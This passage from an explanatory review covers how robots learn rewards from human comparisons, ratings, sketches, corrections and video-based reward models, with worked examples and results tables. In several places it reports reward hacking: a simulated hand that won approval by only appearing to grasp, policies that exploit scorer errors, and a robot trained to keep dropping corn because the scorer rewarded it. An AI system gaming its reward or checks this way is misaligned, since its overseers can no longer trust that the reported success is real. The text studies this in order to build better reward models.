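The main robotics test used eight simulated tasks that already had a written reward, so the researchers could hide that reward from the robot and use it to measure the result. With 700 human choices per task, the policies performed nearly as well as those trained by reinforcement learning on the written reward. People took 3 to 5 seconds per choice, so 700 choices took between 35 minutes and an hour. Their choices were 50% to 100% as useful as error-free choices that a program computed from the written reward.

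On one task with a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than computed ones. The researchers had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which apparently gave the robot helpful early guidance. The human results come from a single training run per task, and a researcher supplied the answers for two of the eight tasks, so the differences between tasks may be partly chance.

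Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 choices for a video game cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with 25 dollars for the computing, so human labour was no longer the overwhelming expense in simulation. A physical robot would still need hours of practice even if the choices were free.

### Ratings against comparisons

Christiano and colleagues report that people gave consistent comparisons of clips much more easily than consistent scores. They also trained reward models on the exact total reward of each clip, and on the robot tasks this worked much worse than training on comparisons. They think the totals varied too widely in size for a model to predict well. A program supplied those totals, so this test measured how well the models could be fitted, not how consistently people score clips.

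*Interactive Robot Task Learning* (Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback with 30 people and a physical Pepper, the humanoid robot from the cube experiment. The robot had to learn a game in which a ball hangs from a cup on a string and the player swings it up and catches it in the cup. Some participants gave each movement one to five stars, while the others watched two movements and chose the better one. For every participant, the robot started from the same demonstration, in which the ball missed the cup.

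The robot first caught the ball after an average of 19 movements with choices and 36 with stars. It caught the ball in 30% of all movements with choices and 18% with stars. Sessions took about seven minutes in both groups, with no significant difference, and people found the two methods about equally demanding.

Interviews suggest one reason for the gap. Several people who gave stars had changed their standard. At first they gave five stars when the ball came close to the cup, but after the first catches they kept five stars for catches. This is the rising standard that Knox and Stone suspected. A learning algorithm that doesn't adjust for the change will treat later near misses as worse than earlier ones. Someone choosing between two movements doesn't have to remember an earlier standard.

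The two groups' robots also used different learning algorithms, so the researchers repeated the experiment with cameras instead of people. The cameras measured the distance between ball and cup, and each algorithm ran 30 times. The comparison algorithm made its first catch after 28 movements and the scoring algorithm after 24, a difference that could easily be chance. The scoring algorithm had the higher share of catches, 25% against 19%. The comparison algorithm is apparently not better in itself, so Hindemith and colleagues attribute its earlier advantage to the human feedback.

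That is a reasonable conclusion, but the cameras supplied exact distances, while a person had only five levels. Some of the disadvantage of star ratings could come from this rounding rather than from shifting standards. Comparisons also depend on what people can see. In OpenAI's experiments, a simulated hand once won approval by only appearing to grasp an object.

### Curves over a video

A choice between two clips conveys little information and doesn't show when one of them went wrong. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) asked people to move through a recorded episode and draw a curve between 0 and 1 showing how far the task seemed to have advanced. The height of the curve at each image is a *progress score*, and a zone at the top is reserved for images in which the robot has succeeded. One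 person can score hundreds of images a minute.

People largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better, but they used different scales. One person might draw the first touch of the drawer handle at 0.3 and another at 0.6. The reward model therefore learns the order of the images and not the exact heights. Whenever the curve is more than 0.2 higher at one image than at another from the same episode, training applies the penalty

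$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\max\{0,\; r_{\text{low}}-r_{\text{high}}+0.1\}$$

where $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the model's own scores for the higher and lower image. Say a person draws a touched handle at 0.3 and a half-open drawer at 0.6, while the model gives them 0.50 and 0.55. The order is right but the gap is too small, so the penalty is 0.05. If the model gives 0.50 and 0.70, there is no penalty. A further penalty pushes the scores of successful images above 0.9 and those of all other images below 0.7. Sketches thus give the reward model a level that stands for success, which comparisons alone can't do.

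The reward model can then score old recordings, including recordings of other tasks. For the task of stacking a green object on a red one, people sketched 1,201 episodes, and the model scored about 37,900. The policy learned from these recordings without moving the robot during training. It succeeded in 60% of tests with familiar objects and 40% with new green objects. For lifting a green object, the figures were 80% and 50%. Each test used only ten starting positions, so these percentages are rough.

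The old recordings were essential. When Cabi and colleagues trained the stacking policy only on stacking episodes, it succeeded in none of the tests with familiar objects. Most of the human time saved therefore came from using one set of sketches to score many hours of unrelated robot experience.

The early reward models also made serious mistakes. Policies often exploited what the researchers call delusions, meaning undesired behaviour to which the model gave a high reward. A person would then sketch some of the episodes where this happened, and the team would retrain the reward model and then the policy. Each task typically needed two or three rounds before the rewards were satisfactory. In a separate experiment, the team updated the reward model while the robot practised inserting a USB key. People sketched 100 demonstrations at the start and about 65 more episodes during training. The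 robot's success rate, averaged over three runs, passed 80% within eight hours.

Sketching suits tasks where a person can tell which of two moments is further along. Cabi and colleagues expect it to work badly for walking, which repeats the same poses, and for tasks where speed matters. Their reward model scores each moment without using earlier ones, so a half-open drawer gets the same score whether the robot is opening it or pushing it shut.

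### Outcome labels and corrections in a large system

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence combined success labels, reinforcement learning and human corrections in one large system, $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). The system is a *vision-language-action model*, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. The researchers then improved it on individual tasks with a method called RECAP.

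The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each episode as a success or a failure. An operator watches some of the episodes and may take over by remote control when something goes wrong. The label determines the reward:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the last step of a success}\\-C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure}\\-1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

$C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large number. A success therefore earns more the sooner it comes, and a failure always earns much less.

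To find out which movements helped, Amin and colleagues train a second network, the *value function*, on all the labelled episodes. It takes the current images and the instruction and predicts the reward still to come. When success is likely, the prediction is roughly minus the number of steps left.

The system then compares each prediction with the one 50 steps later. Suppose the value function predicts −400 as the gripper approaches a drawer and −320 fifty steps later. The robot has used up 50 steps but come 80 steps closer to finishing, so the advantage is

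$$-50+(-320)-(-400)=30$$

If the later prediction is −380, the advantage is −30, because 50 steps of work brought the robot only 20 steps closer.

Actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's new experience counts as positive. For folding T-shirts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they set it so that only about 10% did.

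The policy then learns by imitation from all the episodes, good and bad, with this text as an extra input. When the robot works on its own, the text is always "positive", so the policy produces the kind of movement that did better than expected in training. On T-shirt folding, this method gave far higher throughput than two established reinforcement learning methods trained on the same data.

Unlike training against a fixed classifier, RECAP lets the value function affect the policy only through recorded episodes, and a person has labelled the outcome of every one. If the policy finds a way to look successful without succeeding, the next round of labels can expose it, if the person labelling notices.

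Amin and colleagues measure both the success rate and *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour. The table shows the practice data for each task and the gain over a version trained only on demonstrations.

| Task | Time limit | Episodes without help | Episodes with corrections | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Up by about 50% |
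| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |
| Assemble a cardboard box | 600 seconds | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | About doubled |

Failures fell by about half on the varied laundry and espresso tasks. Final success rates were roughly 90% or higher on every task except varied laundry. Throughput on the box task fell after the first round and rose only after the second. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

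These are strong results for long tasks with cloth, liquids and cardboard. They don't show how much the corrections contributed, because three of the four tasks mixed them with the robot's own attempts. T-shirt folding improved without corrections, so they are not always necessary. But the T-shirt policy already succeeded often, and a policy that rarely succeeds has fewer good attempts to learn from.

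Another experiment tested whether RECAP can remove one specific mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up. The researchers laid the shirt flat in a position from which the earlier policy often got the collar wrong. After two rounds of practice, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. A person only had to apply a stricter definition of success and did not need to write a formula for the collar's position.

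The report of this experiment is inconsistent, however. According to the main text, each round had 600 episodes and the robot learned without any corrections or additional demonstrations. The appendix lists about 1,000 episodes without help and another 658 with corrections. If the appendix is right, the experiment doesn't show that outcome labels alone removed the mistake. The experiment also used only one shirt, in one starting position.

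### Are corrections always good?

RECAP counts every action as positive when an operator has taken over to correct the robot, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if human experts always provide good corrective actions.

They themselves give reasons to doubt that assumption. Taking over interrupts the robot mid-movement, and they write that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality or improve finer points such as speed. On T-shirt folding, the policy became almost as fast as the operators, who then struggled to correct it. Cabi and colleagues give a rough figure for human error in a related setting, where about 15% of their human demonstrations had failed to complete the task by the end of the episode. Those were full demonstrations from several years earlier, and brief corrections by experienced operators may well be better.

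For example, a gripper jams against the edge of a drawer, and the operator takes over and backs the arm away. The value function predicts −400 before the takeover and −390 fifty steps later, so the advantage is −40 and the action would probably count as negative. The operator may have been slow or clumsy, in which case the forced positive mark teaches the policy to be clumsy too. Or backing away may have been right, and the value function underrates the recovery because it has learned from few of them. In that case, the forced mark keeps a valuable example from being counted as negative.

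The rule is therefore most useful early on, when the robot fails often and the value function has been trained on few recoveries. It becomes more questionable as the policy approaches the operator's skill. More practice doesn't necessarily fix a bad correction, since the old episodes stay in the training data and their corrections keep the positive mark. Training two policies on the same episodes, one with forced marks and one with marks from the value function, would test the rule directly. Amin and colleagues say they found the forced marks useful, but the comparisons they present are between training methods, not ways of marking corrections.

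Papers from 2026 have often kept the rule. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which trains humanoid robots for shops, marks all corrections positive regardless of their estimated advantage, so that the robot consistently learns to recover. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a model for tabletop tasks, does the same in its version of RECAP, but in a separate imitation-only stage it keeps only the corrections from successful episodes. This is an easy way to remove some bad examples, but it also discards a good correction if the robot later fails for another reason, and keeps a poor one if the robot succeeds anyway.

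Two other projects try to get more out of each correction. A correction alone shows the robot a better movement but not the reason for it, so in *OopsieRecover* (2026) the operator also states the type of correction, and the system keeps the steps just before the takeover as evidence of what went wrong. For *RePO-VLA* (2026), researchers deliberately put the robot into bad situations, for example by making an object slip, and recorded recoveries from them. They compared their method with a reproduction of RECAP on equal amounts of recovery data and concluded that neither was consistently better. The reproduction left out RECAP's repeated rounds of practice, so the comparison did not test the full method.

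Corrections also require someone to notice the problem in time, which is a heavy burden with many robots. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) instead use a general-purpose reward model to estimate progress from the camera images. The system calls for an operator when the progress score drops sharply, as when the robot loses its grip on an object, or stops rising for a longer period. They measure its reliability by averaging the share of failed episodes in which it calls for help and the share of successful ones in which it doesn't. At the system's best settings, this average was at least 0.96 on each of four simulated tasks.

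Li and colleagues still assume that operators' corrections are valid. They do not use the progress score as a reward, because a policy might learn to exploit the score's errors. A wrong score may still lead the system to interrupt a robot that is doing well or overlook one that is stuck.

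## Reward models trained on large collections of robot video

The HIL-SERL recipe needs a success classifier for each task, trained on about 1,200 labelled images, so a robot that attempts hundreds of tasks would need hundreds of classifiers. Researchers now try to avoid this by training one model that takes a video and a written instruction and returns a score. They can then switch from opening a drawer to placing a mug by changing only the instruction.

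*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods, all of which draw on vision-language models or similar general-purpose networks. The methods differ in what they estimate. Some estimate whether the task is done, some how far it has advanced, and some which of two attempts is better. Others predict the reward still to come, as RECAP's value function does.

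The training data for these models contains too few failed attempts. Open X-Embodiment, the best-known public collection, pools about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, and almost all of them succeed. Laboratories usually filter out failures because they record the demonstrations for imitation learning, where a failed attempt is a bad example. A model trained only on successes could give every video the top score without making any training errors.

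### Making failures out of successes

The cheapest label is the time elapsed. If a successful recording has $T$ images, image $t$ gets the progress score

$$p_t=\frac{t}{T}$$

This assumes that the robot progresses at a steady rate and that the recording stops when the task is done. Suppose a robot spends the first 60 of 100 images finding the drawer handle, has the drawer open by image 80, and then moves its arm back to rest. Image 60 gets 0.6 even though the drawer is still closed, and image 80 gets only 0.8 even though the task is done.

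*Robometer* corrects the second assumption with a few minutes of human work. For each data source, the researchers marked where the task was finished in ten episodes and set a cutoff at the point by which nine of the ten were done, typically 80% to 95% of the way through. Every image after the cutoff counts as complete. Where the endings varied too much for one cutoff, they didn't use the recordings for progress labels.

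The most common test of a progress model checks whether its scores rise during a successful video. This test can't verify either assumption because, as Liang and colleagues point out, any score that rises with time will pass. The model also has to learn from videos in which the task doesn't advance as time passes, and three popular methods create these from successful recordings.

*Clipping* cuts a successful video short and gives it a low score, on the assumption that the robot had not yet met the instruction at the cut. If the instruction is only to open the drawer, a video cut at 85% of its length may already show the drawer open, and the label is then wrong. Chen (2026) acknowledges this problem and trains *RoboJev*, a success detector for robot video, with a fixed weight of one half on artificial failures.

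*Rewinding* plays a video forwards and then backwards, with progress scores that fall during the backward part. It assumes that a reversed success looks like a robot undoing its work. This holds for opening a drawer, which looks like closing one in reverse, but not for pouring nuts onto a plate, because no real failure shows nuts flying back up into the cup. A model can learn to recognise reversed video from such details without learning what a spill looks like.

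*Wrong-instruction pairs* combine the original video with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot opening the middle drawer is labelled a failure at "open the top drawer". This forces the model to use the instruction, but the label is wrong if the video also satisfies the new instruction. A randomly chosen replacement may be "open a drawer", which the robot did.

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues warn that artificial failures must be physically plausible, or they introduce artefacts that a policy can exploit. Tian and colleagues add that altering a success can't faithfully reproduce the mistakes of a robot acting on its own observations. For example, if a demonstrator never misses the handle, the video won't show a gripper closing on air and then pulling, even when played in reverse.

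### RoboReward

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) combined clipping with deliberately wrong instructions. Its model takes a whole episode as input and scores only how it ended, from 1 to 5. The right-hand column applies this scale to the instruction "put the mug on the plate".

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal | The mug has not moved |
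| 2 | A small but insufficient change | The mug is slightly nearer the plate |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements missed | The mug stands beside the plate |
| 4 | One minor requirement missed | The mug is on the plate, but the gripper still holds it |
| 5 | All requirements met | The mug is on the plate and the gripper has let go |

Lee and colleagues chose this five-step scale after an experiment on three simulated tasks. They trained scorers to predict success or failure, a continuous progress score, or progress in five steps, and then trained policies on each scorer's output. Both kinds of progress score worked nearly as well as the simulator's own reward, while the learned success-or-failure score did much worse. They preferred the five-step scale to a continuous one because people can apply it more consistently.

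Up to 1,200 episodes from each source in Open X-Embodiment received a score of 5. For each video, the language model GPT-5 mini described what happened and planned different commands that the video would only partly fulfil. A smaller model then wrote one command for each score from 1 to 4. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot would count as partial progress on a command to put the pepper on the shelf, and as no progress on a command to clean the pot. GPT-5 mini checked the results, along with the scores for clipped videos, and rejected inconsistent ones.

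The collection also includes real failures from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites run robot policies and score each attempt from 0 to 100. The collection has 45,072 examples for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing, and no task description appears in more than one set. One person checked each test example and discarded it if the score didn't fit the video.

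Lee and colleagues trained two versions of RoboReward, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They measured error as the average distance between the predicted and correct scores, so an error of 1 means that predictions are off by one step on average. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.665, the lowest of 22 models. The same network without the robot training had an error of 0.892. Accuracy varied widely between robots, and RoboReward 8B's error on one two-armed robot was 1.394.

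They then retrained the 4B version without some of the artificial failures:

| Training data | Error on the whole test | Error on RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures are too narrow for a general model because they all come from one type of robot, and that artificial failures supply the missing variety. But outside RoboArena, every failure in the test is also artificial, either a clipped video or a video paired with the wrong instruction, so a model trained on such examples should do better on them. On RoboArena, where the robots really failed, removing the artificial failures from training made no difference. The experiment therefore can't show whether artificial failures help a model recognise real failures on other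 robots.

The test may also favour GPT-5 mini, which came second with an error of 0.691. GPT-5 mini had planned the artificial failures and filtered out the ones that conflicted with its own judgements, and the people checking the test could read its explanations. On RoboArena, where human evaluators gave the scores, its error was 0.862, slightly worse than the 0.847 of the small network that RoboReward 8B started from.

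### Does a more accurate scorer train a better robot?

Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 between a scorer's accuracy and the success of the policy trained on its scores. They used the same three simulated tasks, with scorers saved at different stages of training and one that had no robot training. Differences in accuracy statistically account for about 69% of the variation in the policies' results. The relationship is strong, but the scorers ranged from untrained to fully trained on these tasks, so it is less clear whether a small difference between two good general models would matter on a physical robot.

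Average error also counts all mistakes of the same size equally. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts deserve a 5 and the other 90 deserve a 1. One scorer gives every success a 5 and every failure a 2. Its average error is 0.9, yet it ranks every success above every failure. Another scores every attempt correctly except for 10 failures, which it gives a 5. Its average error is only 0.4, but half of the attempts it gives a 5 are failures.

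The most direct evidence comes from a physical WidowX arm. Lee and colleagues took a policy trained by imitation on many tasks and used reinforcement learning to improve it on two new ones, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling out a drawer. They changed only the source of the reward. A person gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise, while RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics, each gave a score from 1 to 5. Training lasted 6,000 steps, or at least 86 episodes, and each result comes from 20 trials.

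| Source of reward | Move the toy monkey | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Twenty trials are enough to show that RoboReward 8B improved the starting policy on both tasks and was probably the better of the two models. If two policies were equally good, a gap as large as 50% against 10% would appear in only about 1% of such comparisons, and a gap as large as 80% against 45% in about 3%.

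The trials are too few to measure the gap between RoboReward and a person as the source of reward. On the drawer task, the gap is two successes out of 20, which two equally good policies would produce about half the time. On the toy monkey task, it is five successes, which would happen about 14% of the time. The person did better on both tasks, so some advantage is plausible, but it could be very small or larger than the table suggests. Repeated trials of a finished policy also don't show how much the results of a second training run with the same reward would differ.

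Two episodes illustrate the scoring mistakes behind Gemini's results. In one, the arm collapsed to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave 5 out of 5. In the other, the robot pulled the drawer open, but the model gave 2.

### Robometer

RoboReward needs a score for every training video, so somebody has to decide whether a real failed attempt deserves a 2 or a 3. *Robometer*, published two months later, avoids this by using comparisons, since a successful attempt can be ranked above a failed one even if it is unclear how far the failed one got.

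Its training collection has over a million videos from 21 kinds of robot, as well as some of people. The model adds up three errors, or *losses*, and training reduces the sum:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{success}}$$

The progress loss uses the time elapsed in successful videos. The model divides progress into ten levels, gives each a probability, and uses the probability-weighted average as the image's score. The success loss applies to a separate yes-or-no output for each image and skips images shortly before completion, where the right answer is often unclear.

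For the preference loss, the model receives one instruction and two videos and predicts which video fits the instruction better. Rules determine the right answer: a success ranks above a failure at the same task, a video of the requested task ranks above a video of another task, and a forward video ranks above a rewound one. Both videos have eight images, so the model can't use length to choose between them.

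Christiano and colleagues' reward model also learned from pairs of clips, but it scored each clip separately and compared the totals. Robometer processes both videos together, so it can compare details directly. A version of Robometer that scored the videos separately was much worse at ranking attempts.

A robot in training normally uses the reward model's progress score, not its preference output. A failed episode without a progress label can still improve that score because the same network produces both outputs. Training the network to tell failed attempts from good ones changes the features the progress score depends on.

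The researchers tested this by adding one component at a time. In the table, *ranking* is the share of pairs of attempts that the model put in the right order minus the share it put in the wrong order. Without ties, a ranking of 0.64 means 82% were right and 18% were wrong. *Gap* is the average difference in final score between successes and failures, on a scale from 0 to 1. The physical robots were in scenes that the model had not trained on.

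| Training | Ranking, simulated tasks | Gap, simulated tasks | Ranking, physical robots | Gap, physical robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed episodes | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Comparisons helped even before the researchers added any failed episodes, and adding those episodes helped further. The usual test, which checks whether scores rise during a successful video, would have missed most of this improvement. On the simulated tasks, the correlation between score and time rose only from 0.96 with progress labels alone to 0.98 after adding comparisons and failed episodes, while the gap between successes and failures quadrupled.

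These results are also better evidence than RoboReward's own test that training on artificial failures helps, because the researchers recorded the test failures on physical robots. The ranking measure fell from 0.64 to 0.48 without rewinding, and to 0.56 without wrong-instruction pairs. What the model learns from rewinding apparently carries over to real failures, even though rewinding can produce strange videos.

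On the same physical recordings, RoboReward 4B reached 0.50, and a version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data reached 0.55. Most of Robometer's advantage over RoboReward therefore came from its larger training collection. RoboReward's five-step scale also produces more ties, which count as neither right nor wrong and move this measure closer to zero.

### Robometer and RoboReward on a physical robot

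The Robometer paper next tested each scoring model by using it to improve a policy on a physical Franka arm for 10,000 steps, about 40 minutes. In one task the robot had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on the table. In the other it had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. The scoring model also decided when the robot had succeeded, which ended the episode or started the second stage. The success rates again come from 20 trials each.

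| Task | Starting policy | After training with RoboReward 4B | After training with Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Corn in the pot, then the lid | 20% | 20% | 70% |

The researchers also counted how many of the successes detected during training were genuine:

| Scoring model | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 4B | 6 | 45 |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 |

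Only 12% of the successes RoboReward detected were real. In many of the false ones, the robot had moved the wrong object. In the two-stage task, RoboReward gave the maximum score for dropping corn near the pot, and the trained robot kept dropping corn into various parts of the dish rack.

The two rows come from different sets of episodes. Each model scored the behaviour of the policy it was training, so early false positives could lead to more. The table leaves out successes that the models missed. Even if one detection in ten were false, 18 correct detections in a row would still be fairly likely.

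The comparison also used RoboReward outside its intended purpose. Lee and colleagues built it to score finished episodes, but here it scored unfinished ones repeatedly. This created many more chances for error than on the WidowX arm, where its scores did improve the policy. The comparison shows that Robometer is the better choice for step-by-step rewards, but it is weaker evidence of which model is better at judging a completed attempt.

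In a separate test, the researchers gave Robometer 100 recorded attempts at seven tasks by a Franka arm, 70 of them failures. Averaged over the tasks, Robometer caught 77% of failures and correctly passed 70% of successes, while RoboReward 4B caught 69% and passed 63%. On towel folding, Robometer caught only 54% of failures. The researchers note that it has no direct information about contact forces or grip firmness, and may miss failures unlike those common in its training data.

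In a larger independent comparison in November 2026, Liang and colleagues tested 27 scoring models on 1,117 videos of physical robots. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to choose between them or to filter a dataset. Scores given during an attempt correlated more closely with how much of the attempt had elapsed than with the state of the task. RoboReward was good at filtering finished episodes but the worst at detecting when a robot undid its own progress, which is consistent with its design and its trouble on the Franka arm.

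### The case for recording real failures

Tian and colleagues argue that artificial failures and general knowledge from the internet are poor substitutes for recordings of robots performing tasks badly. They tested three scoring models on RoboArena videos. One was trained on successes and artificial failures, one was GPT-5 with a detailed prompt, and one was a vision-language model trained further on progress labels. For each pair of attempts at a task, they checked whether the model preferred the same attempt as the human evaluator. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

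The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. In one video, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards.

The method may somewhat understate how well the models perform. Tian and colleagues summed each model's scores over the whole episode, so a slow failure can score higher than a quick success. This could lower agreement on every kind of task, though it doesn't obviously explain why agreement falls as the tasks get harder.

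They then gave the GPT-5 scorer examples of failure in its prompt, without retraining it:

- Written descriptions of common failures made little or no difference.
- Adding videos of real failures improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, but not on tool use.
- Adding a score for every moment of a failed video improved agreement by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

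The scorer produced ten sets of moment-by-moment scores for each pair of attempts, and the researchers kept a set that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had. One human choice per pair was therefore enough to pick out useful examples, and no person had to write the scores. However, the descriptions came from evaluators' comments on the same task, so the gains may be smaller on a task with no recorded robot failures.

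Tian and colleagues want companies and laboratories to stop throwing away the failures that occur in ordinary testing, and to publish them on the scale of today's demonstration collections. They also call for simulated failures, as a supplement to real ones. They answer several objections:

- *Models trained on internet video have already seen plenty of accidents.* Such video rarely shows a robot's mistakes together with a person's judgment of how bad they were.
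- *The real problem is missing senses, such as touch.* People judged these attempts without touch, so its absence can't fully explain the models' high scores.
- *Designers should make models report their uncertainty instead.* It is very hard to estimate how often a model gives false positives using successes alone.
- *Designers should write precise rules for success.* Such rules have been difficult to extend to open-ended settings, though they could work alongside learned scores.

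The reply about touch holds for the RoboArena videos but may not hold for robot video in general. Chen had one person label 200 videos from public datasets, and 65 were too ambiguous to call a success or a failure. More of such ambiguous videos would not help a model much, even if many of them showed failures.

Robometer's gains support the main argument, since its ranking improved with each increase in evidence of failure, but they don't show that the failures have to be real. About 140,000 of its training videos come from collections that mix good and bad attempts, and roughly 100,000 of those are simulated. For the simulated tasks in the earlier table, the researchers made the failures by adding random noise to successful movements.

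It is also unclear how much failure data from one laboratory helps in another. Chen fine-tuned a vision-language model on 52,598 episodes, including real policy failures. On new attempts by a type of arm in the training data, its accuracy, averaged over successes and failures, rose from 88.1% to 95.2%. For robots and laboratories not in the training data, the chance that it scored a random success above a random failure went from 0.90 to 0.89. A laboratory that records its own failures can therefore expect a better scorer for its own robots, but a scorer that works across laboratories probably needs failures from many of them.

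## Why many goals fit the same signals

A scorer can match every label in its training data and still reward a robot for choosing the wrong drawer, because the labels may fit several goals equally well. This is called *underdetermination*. Sometimes the data lacks an example that would rule out a wrong goal. In other cases, the ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

### Five clips and four goals

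Suppose the designers of the drawer robot label five clips. The table shows how these clips, and a sixth that the designers have not recorded, would rate under four candidate goals.

| Clip | Label | Middle drawer open | Any drawer open | Gripper pulled back while closed | Final image resembles the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The gripper grasps the middle handle and pulls the drawer open | Success | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
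| 2. The same, but the arm starts further to the left | Success | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. The arm never moves | Failure | No | No | No | No |
| 4. The gripper closes short of the handle and stays there | Failure | No | No | No | No |
| 5. The open gripper brushes the handle and the arm swings off to the side | Failure | No | No | No | No |
| New: the gripper pulls the top drawer open | Failure | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

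A scorer that has learned any of the four goals scores the first five clips correctly. The new clip separates the intended goal from the other three. Its final image counts as similar to the demonstrations because the arm ends in nearly the same place and the strip of shadow is only slightly higher.

One label rules out three goals here only because the designers want the middle drawer open. If they wanted any drawer open, the label would be "success" and three goals would remain. A yes-or-no label can only split the candidate goals into two groups, so reliably telling four goals apart takes at least two clips.

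Designers seldom record a clip of the top drawer opening when the instruction names a different one. People who demonstrate a task open the right drawer, and people who stage failures copy common mistakes such as missing the handle. Somebody would record the clip on purpose only if they suspected that the scorer might accept any drawer. RoboReward pairs existing videos with different instructions, which can produce the clip without new filming, but only if somebody has already filmed the top drawer opening.

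More recordings help only if some of them separate the goals. If a share $q$ of the clips from some source would do so, the chance that $n$ independent clips include none of them is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand, there is a 30% chance that none of 1,200 clips will show the distinction. If $q$ is zero because the operators never touch the top drawer, collecting more clips will not help.

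### What unlimited data leaves open

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to work out a reward from optimal behaviour and found that a large set of rewards makes the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always fits because it makes every policy equally good, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward that separates the demonstrated policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. This rule excludes the zero reward, but it is an added assumption that doesn't come from the demonstrations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch write in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

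*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extended this analysis to other kinds of data and worked out, for each kind, which changes to the reward would leave an unlimited dataset the same. In the table, "graded errors" means people make fewer mistakes when the difference in reward is larger, as in the formula Christiano and colleagues use for comparisons.

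| Unlimited data | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect demonstrations | The best actions in the situations the expert reaches | Every reward that makes those actions best |
| Demonstrations with graded errors | How much worse each action is than the best one | Shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Comparisons of whole episodes with graded errors | Differences in total reward | Some shaping, and steps the robot cannot reach |
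| Comparisons of clips of any length with graded errors | The reward for every possible step | Only impossible steps |
| Exact total reward of each episode | The totals | Some shaping, and steps the robot cannot reach |

Shaping is a particular way of adding rewards and penalties, as a calculation below shows. If success is worth a total of 1 and failure 0, a success label on a whole episode works like the last row. Such labels identify which episodes succeed, but not which steps earned the reward.

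Comparisons are more informative when people make more mistakes on close calls than on clear ones. If a person prefers clip A to clip B 73% of the time, the formula gives a difference of 1 between their reward sums. If the person never made mistakes, their choices would show only that A is better. Suppose the robot can pull gently, which always leaves the drawer half open, or yank, which opens it fully half the time and otherwise leaves it shut. If a shut drawer is worth 0 and a fully open one 1, yanking is worth 0.5 on average. Pulling gently is the better policy if a half-open drawer is worth 0.6, but not if it is worth 0.4. Error-free comparisons rank the three outcomes the same way in both cases, so they can't show which policy is better.

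### Two changes that comparisons can miss

The formula for comparisons uses only the difference between two reward sums, so a constant $c$ added to the reward at every step cancels out when both clips have $n$ steps:

$$(R_A+nc)-(R_B+nc)=R_A-R_B$$

Comparisons of equal-length clips therefore can't detect the constant. The constant does no harm if every episode has the same length. But suppose opening the drawer earns 1 and ends the episode, the time limit is 100 steps, and there is no discounting. With an extra 0.1 per step, a robot that opens the drawer at step 20 earns 3, while one that never opens it earns 10. The table's result for clips of any length avoids this problem because people also compare long clips with short ones.

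*Potential-based shaping* changes the reward without changing which policy is best. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and replaces the reward $R$ for moving from $s$ to the next state $s'$ with

$$R'=R+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

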